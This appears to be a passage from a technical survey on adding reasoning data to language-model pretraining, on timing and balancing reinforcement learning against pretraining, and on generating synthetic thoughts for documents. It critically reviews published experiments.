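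Other 2026 recipes follow the same pattern. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) keeps SFT-style data in the 20-trillion-token pretraining of a 550-billion-parameter model. It also adds multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with chains of thought written by a Qwen model, so developers are already training models on reasoning about values at this stage. *EngGPT2* (2026) reuses an NVIDIA dataset that Qwen and DeepSeek models helped to write. *ZGCM-1* (2026) includes reasoning data in all three stages of mid-training, which use progressively longer texts.

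Some of the newer training data records actions as well as thoughts. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses 39.4 billion tokens of agent traces in mid-training. Each trace records a model working through a task with tools such as a command line or a file editor. In an early snapshot of this data, the model took more than 20 turns in about a third of the traces. Filtering removed about 1% of the traces, mostly unfinished runs and repeated loops that ended in failure.

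### Why adoption is weak evidence of benefit

Developers presumably add this data because they believe it works. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) justifies the choice by citing an earlier controlled study of adding reasoning data during pretraining. The finished models' scores can't confirm that the data works, because each recipe changes many things at once. For example, the base version of Nemotron 3 Nano scores 82.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 61.1% for a Qwen base model of similar size. But the two differ in architecture and training data, so the gap could have several causes.

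Tests within a single recipe are more informative. Olmo 3 compares training on an intermediate mid-training mix with and without thinking traces and instruction data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including both raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. But the test removed both kinds of data together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thinking traces.

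A smaller test in *Olmo 3* isolated the effect of the two new reasoning datasets. Replacing some of the web text with them raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 18.4% to 26.8%, and on one coding benchmark from 7.9% to 19.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55.2% to 53.7%. The comparison shows only that the reasoning data was more useful than web text for mathematics and code.

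Gains can also come from familiarity with a benchmark's style. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA generated questions and answers modelled on the training examples of public benchmarks, without using the test questions. In a 100-billion-token trial, adding this data raised accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8% to 41.9%, while average mathematics accuracy barely changed, from 87.6% to 87.9%. The GPQA gain could reflect better scientific reasoning or more practice with similar questions.

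Droste and colleagues write that early exposure to instruction and reasoning text "measurably strengthens" the base model's chain-of-thought behaviour. Their published experiments on the pretraining mixture don't test this claim, because they held the English data fixed and varied only the German and other non-English text.

Model-written reasoning in pretraining data also makes it harder to tell what ordinary pretraining achieves. DeepSeek-R1 learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, so a model pretrained on its answers inherits some of the results of that training. If the new model reasons well before its own post-training, this does not show that predicting human writing would have been enough. The older models are better, though imperfect, evidence. Cohere's pretraining data is proprietary, for example, so outsiders can't check how much model-written reasoning it contained.

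### What developers have said about newer methods

Adding reasoning text to a corpus still means training by next-token prediction. Reinforcement pretraining and hidden-state reasoning would be larger changes, and no leading developer appears to have said publicly that one of its flagship models uses either. NVIDIA's researchers developed RLP, but the pretraining section of *Nemotron 3 Nano* mentions neither approach. The "LatentMoE" layers in Nemotron 3 Ultra are a kind of expert layer, in which only some parts of the layer process each token, and are unrelated to latent thoughts.

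ByteDance has released small looped models called Ouro, so hidden-state reasoning has at least reached openly available research models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they pretrain their leading models than developers with open recipes do, so the lack of an announcement from them is only weak evidence that they don't use these methods.

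## Experiments on small models trained from scratch

A released model has learned from trillions of tokens that nobody can inspect in full, so it is hard to tell whether it worked out an answer or had seen something close to it. Researchers who train a small model from scratch choose everything it sees. They can withhold one fact, or one way of combining facts, and then test the model on what they withheld. They can also repeat a run with a single change, which is too expensive with a large model. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000, and that a run on synthetic data with a model below 100 million parameters costs 100 to 1,000 times less than a large run on real text.

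These artificial settings are much simpler than the web. A chess model has only moves to learn, and every puzzle has one right answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

### Learning facts and learning to use them

Including worked reasoning in the training data leaves fewer tokens for facts. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of training tokens between the two. Their artificial world has 64 entities and 8 relations, and each relation maps every entity to exactly one entity. If the entities were people, one fact might be "Ann's boss is Ben" and another "Ben's neighbour is Cara". A reasoning trace applies several relations in a row and names the entity reached at each step, so the trace for "Ann's boss's neighbour" is "Ben, Cara".

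Every fact appears on its own in the training data, but the traces use only some of them. If the traces leave out "Ben's neighbour is Cara", for example, the model can still learn this fact, but no training example uses it as a step in a chain. Every test chain needs at least one such fact.

A one-layer Transformer trained on a mixture of single facts and traces was more accurate on these chains than one trained on either alone. The best share of single facts generally rose as the chains got longer and fell as the traces left out more facts. The second trend did not hold in a couple of settings, where several mixtures did about equally well.

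One might expect longer chains to require more practice at chaining, not less. Huang and colleagues explain the result with a simplified linear model. Let β be the weight on single facts in the training loss, 1 − β the weight on traces, L the length of the chains, and p the fraction of facts that the traces use. To a first approximation, the model's improvement on the left-out facts is proportional to

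$$\beta\,(1-\beta)\left(\beta+\frac{1-\beta}{pL}\right)$$

The factor β is there because only single-fact examples teach the left-out facts, and the factor 1 − β because only traces teach the model to use a fact at a later step. The model can't learn much from the later steps of a trace until it knows the facts that the traces use, so the bracket measures how well it knows them. Single-fact examples teach these facts directly. A trace spreads its weight over L steps, and at the start of training only the first step teaches the model a fact, so the model learns facts more slowly from longer traces.

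The expression is largest when

$$\beta=\frac{1}{2-z+\sqrt{z^2-z+1}},\qquad z=pL$$

If the traces use half of the facts, the best weight on single facts is 0.50 for two-step chains, 0.58 for four-step chains and 0.62 for eight-step chains. It never exceeds two thirds, so traces should get at least a third of the weight even for very long chains. In a second experiment, with 32 people and 32 relations described in ordinary sentences, mixtures again beat single facts alone and traces alone, and the best mixture for four-step questions had more single facts than the best mixture for shorter ones.

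A test on real mathematical text is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens from a mix of FineMath, a corpus of mathematical web pages, and MathLake, a collection of worked solutions. They used only 277 million distinct tokens of MathLake, so increasing its share of the mix also meant repeating it more. The table gives the loss on solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The number of passes over MathLake is calculated from the token counts.

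| Share of worked solutions | Approximate passes over them | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7 | 1.608 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

A share of about a fifth worked best. With worked solutions alone, training loss fell to 0.2 while the GSM8K loss kept rising, which suggests that the model was memorising the solutions. The experiment supports mixing the two sources, but it is weak evidence for the formula because web pages about mathematics contain reasoning as well as facts. It also measured loss, not accuracy, and was run without any SFT or reinforcement learning.

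### When to introduce reasoning examples

Huang and colleagues also varied when worked solutions first appeared in training. The solutions always made up a fifth of all training tokens, and the model saw only web pages until they appeared. The GSM8K loss was 1.744 when solutions were included from the beginning, 1.771 when they started 40% of the way through training, and 2.411 when they started at 80%.

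A moderate delay therefore did little harm. Waiting until 80% did much more, but this may be because the last fifth of that run consisted entirely of repeated solutions, rather than because the solutions came late. A developer who introduces solutions late but mixes them with plenty of other text might avoid most of that harm.

Allen-Zhu recommends starting early for a different reason, based on experiments with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on at least 1 trillion tokens of filtered web text, some of it rewritten by language models. In one test, the model receives the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, the name of the person in the first group born in the same year. It must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

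Almost every model stayed within 5 points of that figure. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When a simpler test stated the requested year directly, with no unrelated text, every model found it at least 99% of the time. The models therefore had difficulty following the link from one person to another.

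Model size does not seem to be the main obstacle. In Allen-Zhu's earlier synthetic experiments, a Transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters learned multi-step lookups almost perfectly when the corpus contained many examples. Allen-Zhu concludes that simple two-step examples should appear well before the trillionth token, so that a model's internal states adapt to reasoning while it is still gaining knowledge. Related experiments on error correction suggest that teaching a missing skill later can take about as much training as pretraining.

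None of the 64 runs tests the recommendation by adding such examples early in one model's training and late in another's. The test also appears to require the year without a written chain of thought. A model that first wrote down whose birth year matched would have two easy lookups to do, so a model that fails this test might still pass if it could write out its reasoning.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

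The remaining experiments add reinforcement learning, with rewards mostly for correct answers to set problems. They test when to begin this training and how much of it to do. They do not test reinforcement pretraining, which rewards a model for thoughts that help it predict ordinary text. Bansal and colleagues describe their work as a precursor to such methods, since it leaves both the next-token loss and the usual reinforcement-learning objective unchanged.

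Shen and colleagues used chess, which makes it possible to vary both stages many times. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. The models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and each move takes four. SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, so their chains of thought consist only of chess moves. In the final stage, a model had to solve puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if every move matched the known solution.

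The experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning across four model sizes. With a fixed compute budget, a longer pretraining run gives reinforcement learning a better starting point but leaves less compute for it. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute that went to reinforcement learning in the best run rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, the model was too weak to benefit much from reinforcement learning, while at larger ones, additional pretraining brought diminishing gains.

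Shen and colleagues summarised the results for pass@1 in a formula:

$$R = f(L_{\text{pre}}) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

R is the score after reinforcement learning with compute C_RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. The first term depends only on the pretraining loss. The rank correlation between that loss and the score had an absolute value between 0.93 and 0.99, with lower loss predicting better play. In the second term, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same amount, g, to the score, and g grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with model size N. Longer pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and also increases the gain from further reinforcement learning.

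The formula assumes that scores rise along a straight line, so it applies only before they begin to level off. Within that range, it gives a best share for reinforcement learning of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the budget where that size becomes the best choice.

These shares would be different for a user who cared about pass@16 because they could check many answers instead of needing one reliable answer. In the larger models, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining often raised it.

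Shen and colleagues also tested mathematics, applying reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. As in chess, lower pretraining loss predicted higher scores after reinforcement learning, and longer pretraining made scores rise faster during it. They did not work out the best division of compute for this model. The shares they found for chess are based on counts of arithmetic operations. Equal numbers of operations can take very different amounts of time, so a developer with a deadline might prefer another split.

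### Reinforcement learning on unfinished models

The chess results suggest that reinforcement learning is a poor use of a small budget, but it can work on a model early in pretraining. Bansal and colleagues saved checkpoints while training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, then trained each checkpoint further until it stopped improving. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% for the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model saw no worked solutions to the training problems in this stage.

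In that comparison, SFT was limited to one worked solution per problem. The dataset contains about 23 per problem, and SFT on all of them produced higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning on the base model therefore looks most useful when good demonstrations are scarce.

The four billion tokens of pretraining also understate the total compute. The published settings allow ten passes over about 80,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or roughly 26 million attempts. If an attempt averages 150 tokens, the model generates nearly as many tokens during reinforcement learning as it was pretrained on. Each generated token takes about a third more compute than a pretraining token under the accounting in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, because the model has to generate it before training on it. Bansal and colleagues show that early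 reinforcement learning can work, but they don't show that it is a better use of compute than continuing to pretrain.

The failures on some random seeds were also easy to miss by looking only at the training reward. Two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had nearly identical rewards on the training problems, but one improved substantially on GSM8K while the other ended with a validation reward of about 10%, all of it from a small bonus for correct formatting.

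On the harder MATH problems, adding more mathematics to the pretraining corpus increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Using a bigger model did not, although the bigger model scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning. The extra 10 billion tokens increased pretraining compute by a fifth, while the bigger model roughly quadrupled it.

About 1.1 billion of those tokens, though, were solutions to problems in the style of MATH, written as conversations or programs. The result shows the value of data that closely matches the later task, but it is less clear that general reasoning text would have helped as much.

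### Overlapping the stages

Reinforcement learning can start early and run alongside other training. Bansal and colleagues also tried computing one update from SFT and one from reinforcement learning at each step, then applying their average. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one worked solution per problem, though it lowered pass@1. It also avoided a side effect of SFT, which lowered the model's average score on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points.

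*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* extends the overlap to pretraining. It uses the likelihood view of reinforcement learning to apply one loss to every source of data. Its main experiment trains a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of solutions to logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must work out which floor of a building each person lives on. Clues refer to people directly or through their position and friendships, as in "the best friend of the person on floor 19". A program wrote the solutions, so they are always correct.

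The solutions are designed to omit certain combinations. They include clues about the person on the highest floor and about someone's best friend, but never "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". The model first encounters this combination during reinforcement learning, where it has to work out the answer itself.

In the staged version, the model trains on general text, then on puzzle solutions, and then begins reinforcement learning. In the overlapping version, training on the solutions starts in roughly the last fifth of pretraining and continues during reinforcement learning. The best overlapping runs ended with higher accuracy than the best staged run, both on puzzles of the sizes used in training (at most 11 people) and on puzzles with 12 people.

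This comparison is somewhat biased towards the overlapping method. The researchers tried at least 25 overlapping mixtures but only six staged versions, and chose the best of each by its test results, so the overlapping method had more chances of a lucky result. When total compute is taken into account, staged training had the highest accuracy at intermediate budgets. Overlapping did better at the smallest and largest budgets, and on the 12-person puzzles at almost every budget.

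The evidence that overlapping reduces forgetting is stronger. Before reinforcement learning, even the staged model that forgot least had a clearly higher loss on general text than a reference model never trained on the puzzles. All five overlapping models stayed close to the reference model's loss, as expected, since they were still training on general text when they learned the puzzles.

Accuracy before reinforcement learning predicted the final result poorly. Among the staged models, the one with the best initial accuracy on new combinations of clues, 2.1%, reached only 12.2% after reinforcement learning, while another rose from 1.2% to 21.8%. Pretraining loss was a reliable predictor in the chess experiments, where the models differed mainly in size and length of pretraining. The staged puzzle models shared the same pretraining and differed in how intensively they had been trained on the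 solutions, a difference that initial accuracy did not reflect well.

A second experiment used a 0.76-billion-parameter model and a more varied mixture of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning traces. Adding up to 5% of this text during reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed accuracy on mathematics and lowered accuracy on coding. But after further reinforcement learning on coding, the models trained on mixtures were more accurate than the staged model. Overlapping therefore took longer to help on realistic data than on puzzles.

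### Does reinforcement learning sharpen or extend?

Whether the timing of reinforcement learning matters depends partly on what it does to a model. If it only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already find, which is called sharpening, the important abilities have to come from earlier training. If it can also extend what the model can solve, there is more reason to do a lot of reinforcement learning.

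The case for sharpening is based on the crossing in pass@k that Yue and colleagues found. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a recent example, in which reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to a likely cause. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems the model never solves, and those are the problems where the model most needs a new approach. The paper proposes a curriculum as a remedy.

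Others argue that reinforcement learning (RL) does more than raise the probability of answers the base model could already produce. Shen and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes improvements on hard problems to a few decisions that the base model would not have made.

In chess, researchers can test directly whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, because they can compare the probability of every legal move before and after training. If it did, each new probability would be proportional to the old one raised to some power α greater than 1. Suppose a model gives a wrong move a probability of 60% and the correct move 4%, a ratio of 15 to 1. With α = 2, the ratio becomes 225 to 1. This kind of sharpening can never make the correct move more likely than the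 wrong one.

Shen and colleagues found that this rule fits only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but also strengthened wrong moves. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 barely changed.

A model may still be able to find a move that it plays less than 5% of the time. In a one-move puzzle, a model that plays the right move 4% of the time has a 48% chance of finding it at least once in 16 tries, and will almost certainly find it in 128. Raising the probability of such a move would count as sharpening under the test that Yue and colleagues used. The chess results show that reinforcement learning can reverse a model's preferences, but not that it can create an ability.

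Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT is responsible for the sharpening pattern, since pass@32 fell only when reinforcement learning followed SFT. They think SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so the model has little left to discover during reinforcement learning. But SFT had raised pass@32 considerably, and on GSM8K, reinforcement learning ended at about the same pass@32 with or without SFT first. The sharpening label therefore partly reflects the higher starting point after SFT. Thirty-two tries are also too few to show which problems a weak base model could solve with more.

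The floor puzzles are the clearest case of extension. The table gives results for the staged model with the best final accuracy. All three rows use the combinations of clues that were absent from the solutions. The results for 8–9 people come from one set of reinforcement-learning runs. The rest come from another set, which also included training on puzzles with 10–11 people.

| People in puzzle | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
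|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 1.9% | 24.5% | 12.8% | 73.5% |
| 10–11 | 0.03% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 64.8% |
| 12 | 0% | 5.6% | 0% | 35.9% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 1,024 puzzles with 12 people in 64 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved more than a third of them within 16 attempts. Luckier sampling from the original model is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The result also shows that SFT-like training does not always lead to sharpening. This model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, but they did not cover the combinations that appeared later. Among the puzzles they did cover, the model already solved nearly all within 16 attempts, so there was little room to extend the set it could solve. This fits Bansal and colleagues' explanation that sharpening depends on prior exposure to the same problems.

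The training problems also let the model work up to harder puzzles. At the start, it would almost never have solved a puzzle with 10 or 11 people, but with 16 attempts it could solve about one in eight of the new combinations with 8 or 9 people. It could learn from those successes and apply what it learned to larger puzzles. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with arithmetic problems just beyond the range covered in pretraining.

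Whether reinforcement learning sharpens or extends a model therefore seems to depend on how the training problems relate to what the model already knows. It extends the model when the problems require new combinations of familiar steps and the model sometimes solves them. All the clear examples come from small models and artificial tasks, where researchers can keep such combinations out of the corpus. A large model trained on the web has probably seen many more of these combinations, which may be one reason sharpening is the more common finding in released models.

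## Adding reasoning text to the pretraining corpus

The experiments on small models suggest that reinforcement learning works best on skills a model has already seen in pretraining. Developers can apply this finding by changing the corpus while keeping the next-token loss. Some groups add worked questions and answers like those developers already collect for SFT. Others have a model write out the reasoning left unstated in ordinary documents.

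### Existing reasoning examples, added early

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model saw only general text, including web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from reasoning examples, which the researchers had in two sets. The small set holds 1.2 million carefully chosen examples, which average more than 10,000 tokens each and contain long chains of thought by strong models. The large set holds 336 billion tokens and covers more subjects, but its answers average only about 550 tokens and vary in quality.

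All four models then went through SFT on the small set. The averages after SFT are lower because the tests at that stage are harder.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Mathematics after pretraining | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 47.2 | 29.9 |
| Small set | 55.0 | 52.6 | 37.3 |
| Large set | 64.1 | 75.6 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 72.4 | 51.0 |

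Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters most in pretraining, but repetition may explain part of the difference. The small set contains roughly 12 billion tokens, so filling a fifth of a trillion-token run with it takes about 17 passes, while the large set would fill the same share in less than one pass. Huang and colleagues found little benefit from worked solutions repeated about that many times, although in their test the solutions also made up half of the mix.

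Data quality mattered more in SFT. The three models pretrained on reasoning data averaged 45.0 after SFT on the small set and 31.5 after SFT on the large one. Doubling the SFT data from the large set barely changed the average and lowered the mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5.

Adding the small set to the large one in pretraining made no difference before SFT but gave a 4.3-point lead afterward. Akter and colleagues call this a latent benefit of high-quality data. However, SFT used the same small set, so the model with the lead had trained on those examples in both stages.

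### Could later fine-tuning catch up?

To test this, Akter and colleagues gave the model pretrained without reasoning data twice as much SFT. Its average score rose to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained on reasoning data. They take this as proof that SFT cannot replace early exposure.

The result is closer than that conclusion suggests. Most of the remaining gap came from coding, where the model with doubled SFT scored 14.6 and the model pretrained on reasoning text scored 24.8. The doubled-SFT model was 2.5 points behind in mathematics and slightly ahead in science. It had also seen much less reasoning text. The other model saw 200 billion tokens of it, a fifth of pretraining, whereas SFT covered 4.8 million examples, or about 48 billion tokens at the small set's average length. Doubling SFT therefore added perhaps a quarter of the amount used in pretraining. A fair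 test of timing would move the same reasoning tokens between pretraining and SFT.

The advantage did survive reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the model pretrained on both sets reached 45.2%, against 12.3% for the model without reasoning data. Akter and colleagues also write that the advantage widens at every stage of post-training, but their detailed scores show a more mixed pattern. On the eight tests they report both after SFT and after reinforcement learning, the average lead went from 20.8 points to 18.7. Three tests appear at all three stages with clear differences in direction:

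| Test | After pretraining (without / with) | After SFT (without / with) | After reinforcement learning (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.7 / 85.1 | 81.2 / 92.8 | 83.8 / 93.1 |
| MATH-500 | 34.6 / 59.6 | 69.9 / 90.9 | 72.1 / 87.1 |
| MMLU | 61.7 / 65.4 | 52.1 / 73.5 | 41.1 / 72.9 |

In mathematics, later training closed a good part of the gap between the models with and without reasoning data, though on GSM8K the stronger model had little room left to improve. On MMLU, the gap grew because the model without reasoning data lost 20 points. That model may have forgotten some of what it knew or stopped giving answers in the expected format, so the drop may not reflect worse reasoning.

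These experiments are good evidence that including reasoning data in pretraining has a lasting benefit, but much weaker evidence that later training could never provide that benefit.

### Preparing a finished model for reinforcement learning

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added reasoning data to finished base models from Llama, Meta's family of open models. This should do little good if reasoning data has to come early. They began by giving Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B identical reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen improved steadily and wrote gradually longer solutions. Llama's scores barely rose, and it typically gave its final answer immediately, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

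Wang and colleagues then mid-trained the Llama model in different ways, each on 20 billion tokens, before repeating the reinforcement learning. Mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a filtered corpus of mathematical web pages, led to clear gains after reinforcement learning. With FineMath-4plus, another such corpus, the model improved little and kept repeating itself.

Next, they replaced a tenth of the web pages with questions and answers. Short worked solutions gave no improvement over web pages alone until the mix also included 1% of general instruction data. Long chains of thought, including ones that check and revise earlier steps, helped much more but made reinforcement learning unstable. Responses suddenly grew very long and accuracy dropped. The researchers dealt with this by changing the prompt and gradually raising the length limit during training.

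The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mid-training at a constant learning rate, followed by 20 billion tokens with short solutions, long solutions or both. After reinforcement learning, the models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Some of the benefit of longer mid-training appeared only after reinforcement learning, so a developer who judged a corpus by base-model scores alone could reject a useful one.

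*PRISM* used a much shorter mid-training stage of about 27 billion tokens, which raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 from 6.5% to 73.5%. The same study varied the timing for a 3-billion-parameter IBM model. Mid-training from two earlier checkpoints led to 65.9% and 61.7% on MATH-500, compared with 77.4% from the finished base model. The finished model was probably stronger to begin with, so this doesn't show that later mid-training is better, but it also doesn't support the view that reasoning data must come early.

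Not every developer puts model-written text into pretraining. Microsoft AI (2026) excluded it from the pretraining of its MAI-Thinking-1 model, tried to remove it from the web pages it collected, and emphasised science, mathematics and code in mid-training instead. Mid-training may therefore be early enough to get much of the benefit, at least in mathematics. To test this directly, researchers would need to train one model on reasoning data throughout pretraining and another on the same data in mid-training.

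### Writing out the thoughts behind a document

Question-and-answer sets cover mostly mathematics, science and code, because those are the subjects in which people set problems. Ordinary documents cover everything else. Ruan and colleagues developed a way to turn them into reasoning data, which works on the baker's page as follows:

1. Split the document into chunks. Suppose one chunk ends with the question and the next begins with the answer, 15.
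2. Show a language model the earlier text and the next chunk, and ask for the background knowledge and reasoning that connect them. It might write "4 × 6 = 24, less 9".
3. Insert this thought either before or after the chunk, between special tokens that mark it as a thought.
4. Train on the combined text with the ordinary next-token loss.

When the thought comes before the chunk of text, the model learns to think first and then predict the text. Putting the thought after the chunk teaches it to infer the reasoning from a finished text, a skill it will need to write training data for itself.

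Ruan and colleagues tested this by continuing to pretrain a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. The model reached 5.7% accuracy on MATH when trained on the raw pages, 19.4% when trained on synthetic paraphrases of them, and 25.4% when trained on pages with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruan and colleagues did not see an improvement in loss on mathematical web text. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from practice at writing out steps, not from understanding the pages better.

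### Bootstrapping without a teacher

Ruan and colleagues also had the model write its own thoughts, in a loop based on expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables. The model first learned the format from a limited set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. In each later round, it read a chunk x, sampled several candidate thoughts z₁, z₂ and so on, and gave each one the weight

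$$w_k=\frac{p_\theta(z_k)\,p_\theta(x\mid z_k)}{q(z_k\mid x)}$$

The method then samples one thought with probability proportional to its weight and adds it to the training data. The model trains on the chosen thoughts and the original text, then starts the next round.

The model computes all three probabilities, which also depend on the earlier text. The factor p(x | z) is high if the thought makes the chunk easier to predict. The ratio p(z)/q(z | x) penalizes copying, like the penalty in the likelihood bound, so it is low for a thought that reveals the ending.

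Here is one selection with invented figures, in which the chunk is the answer "15":

| Candidate thought | p(x given z) | p(z) / q(z given x) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 6 = 24, less 9" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 46% |
| "School arithmetic; expect a small whole number" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 26% |
| "6 + 9" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 23% |
| "The answer is 15" | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5% |

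If the method chose by prediction alone, it would choose "The answer is 15". The ratio makes that thought the least likely choice, because the model would rarely have written it without seeing the answer. But the formula doesn't check the arithmetic. "6 + 9" scores lower than the correct calculation only because, in this example, the model is less likely to write it unprompted. A model that tends to write flawed reasoning would select thoughts with the same flaws.

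Real thoughts are also far longer than these. Small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a long thought, so a single candidate can end up with nearly all the weight.

The loop kept improving the 1.1-billion-parameter model for at least three rounds, and the bootstrapped models clearly outperformed models trained on raw data. Sampling more candidates per chunk increased the gain, as one would expect if selecting among them helps.

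### Simpler and more selective successors

In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an existing open model reads a whole document and adds one long thinking passage at the end, without chunking or selection. In runs of up to 100 billion tokens, adding these passages made training about three times as data-efficient, and it improved a 3-billion-parameter model by more than 10% on several reasoning benchmarks after post-training. Because the passage comes after the document, it cannot help the model predict that document. The model instead learns from the explanation, much as it would from a commentary. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) again places thoughts inside the text, with a teacher model choosing the positions during mid-training.

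Kim and colleagues applied the idea to general web pages. They had only 200 million tokens of real text, and trained 300-million-parameter models on it until further training stopped helping. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much larger model, generated up to 32 thoughts for each document, spaced evenly through it. Kim and colleagues measured the loss on new web pages without thoughts.

They estimate that a model trained on real text alone would need 1.80 times as much of it to reach the same loss. The figure for 32 separate paraphrases of each document was 1.48, but joining the paraphrases and the original into one long document raised it to 1.64. About half of the advantage of thoughts over separate paraphrases was therefore available without any reasoning. The best runs with thoughts also trained for about five times as many steps as those with separate paraphrases, so the comparison shows what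 is possible when text is scarce and computation is plentiful.

*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) chooses more carefully where to add a thought. The method ranks a document's sentences by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and considers the hardest to predict first. A language model then rejects sentences that nobody could infer from the earlier text, such as those that introduce an arbitrary name or date. For each remaining position, up to one per 1,000 tokens, the model writes several explanatory notes of 500 to 1,000 words and rewrites them piece by piece, keeping each change that makes the following passage easier to predict. If no note lowers that passage's perplexity, the method adds nothing.

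With these notes, perplexity on the selected passages fell from 24.8 to 20.5. About two thirds of that drop came from the notes as first written, and the rest from the rewriting.

Que and colleagues then trained two 680-million-parameter models from scratch, one on about 523 billion tokens without notes and the other on about 542 billion with them. The notes raised scores on all eleven tests of knowledge and reasoning, by between 0.4 and 2.1 points. One of the largest gains was on GPQA-Diamond, from 25.8% to 27.9%, but that test has four options per question, so both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The gain on MATH, from 34.2% to 35.7%, is more informative. Notes covered only about 4% of the original text in the mix, which may be why the effects were small. The researchers didn't train a third model with unselected notes, so the experiment can't show whether selecting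 the notes carefully improved the results.

### Is the gain just copied from a stronger model?

GPT-4o-mini is much better at mathematics than a 1.1-billion-parameter model. When it writes the missing step in a proof, it adds mathematics from its own training, and the smaller model may improve by copying it. This is distillation, the transfer of one model's abilities to another through its outputs. Distillation is useful in practice, but improvement through it would not support the claim that ordinary documents contain hidden reasoning from which a model can learn more. It would also offer little to a developer who already has the strongest model available.

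Distillation could explain much of the gain that Ruan and colleagues report. Paraphrases alone produced 13.7 of the 19.7 points gained on MATH, and they were designed to add no new reasoning. The remaining 6 points could also come from distillation, because the teacher has more room to add knowledge when it writes a thought than when it writes a paraphrase.

The bootstrapping results are harder to explain this way. In each new round, the training data came from the model itself, and the only outside check was the original text. GPT-4o-mini's first examples taught the model how to write thoughts, but they do not easily explain why it kept improving over three rounds. The loop uses the original text to pick out thoughts that are better than the model's average, and training makes such thoughts more common. Still, this shows only that some improvement is possible without a stronger teacher,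 and the 25.4% on MATH came from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts.

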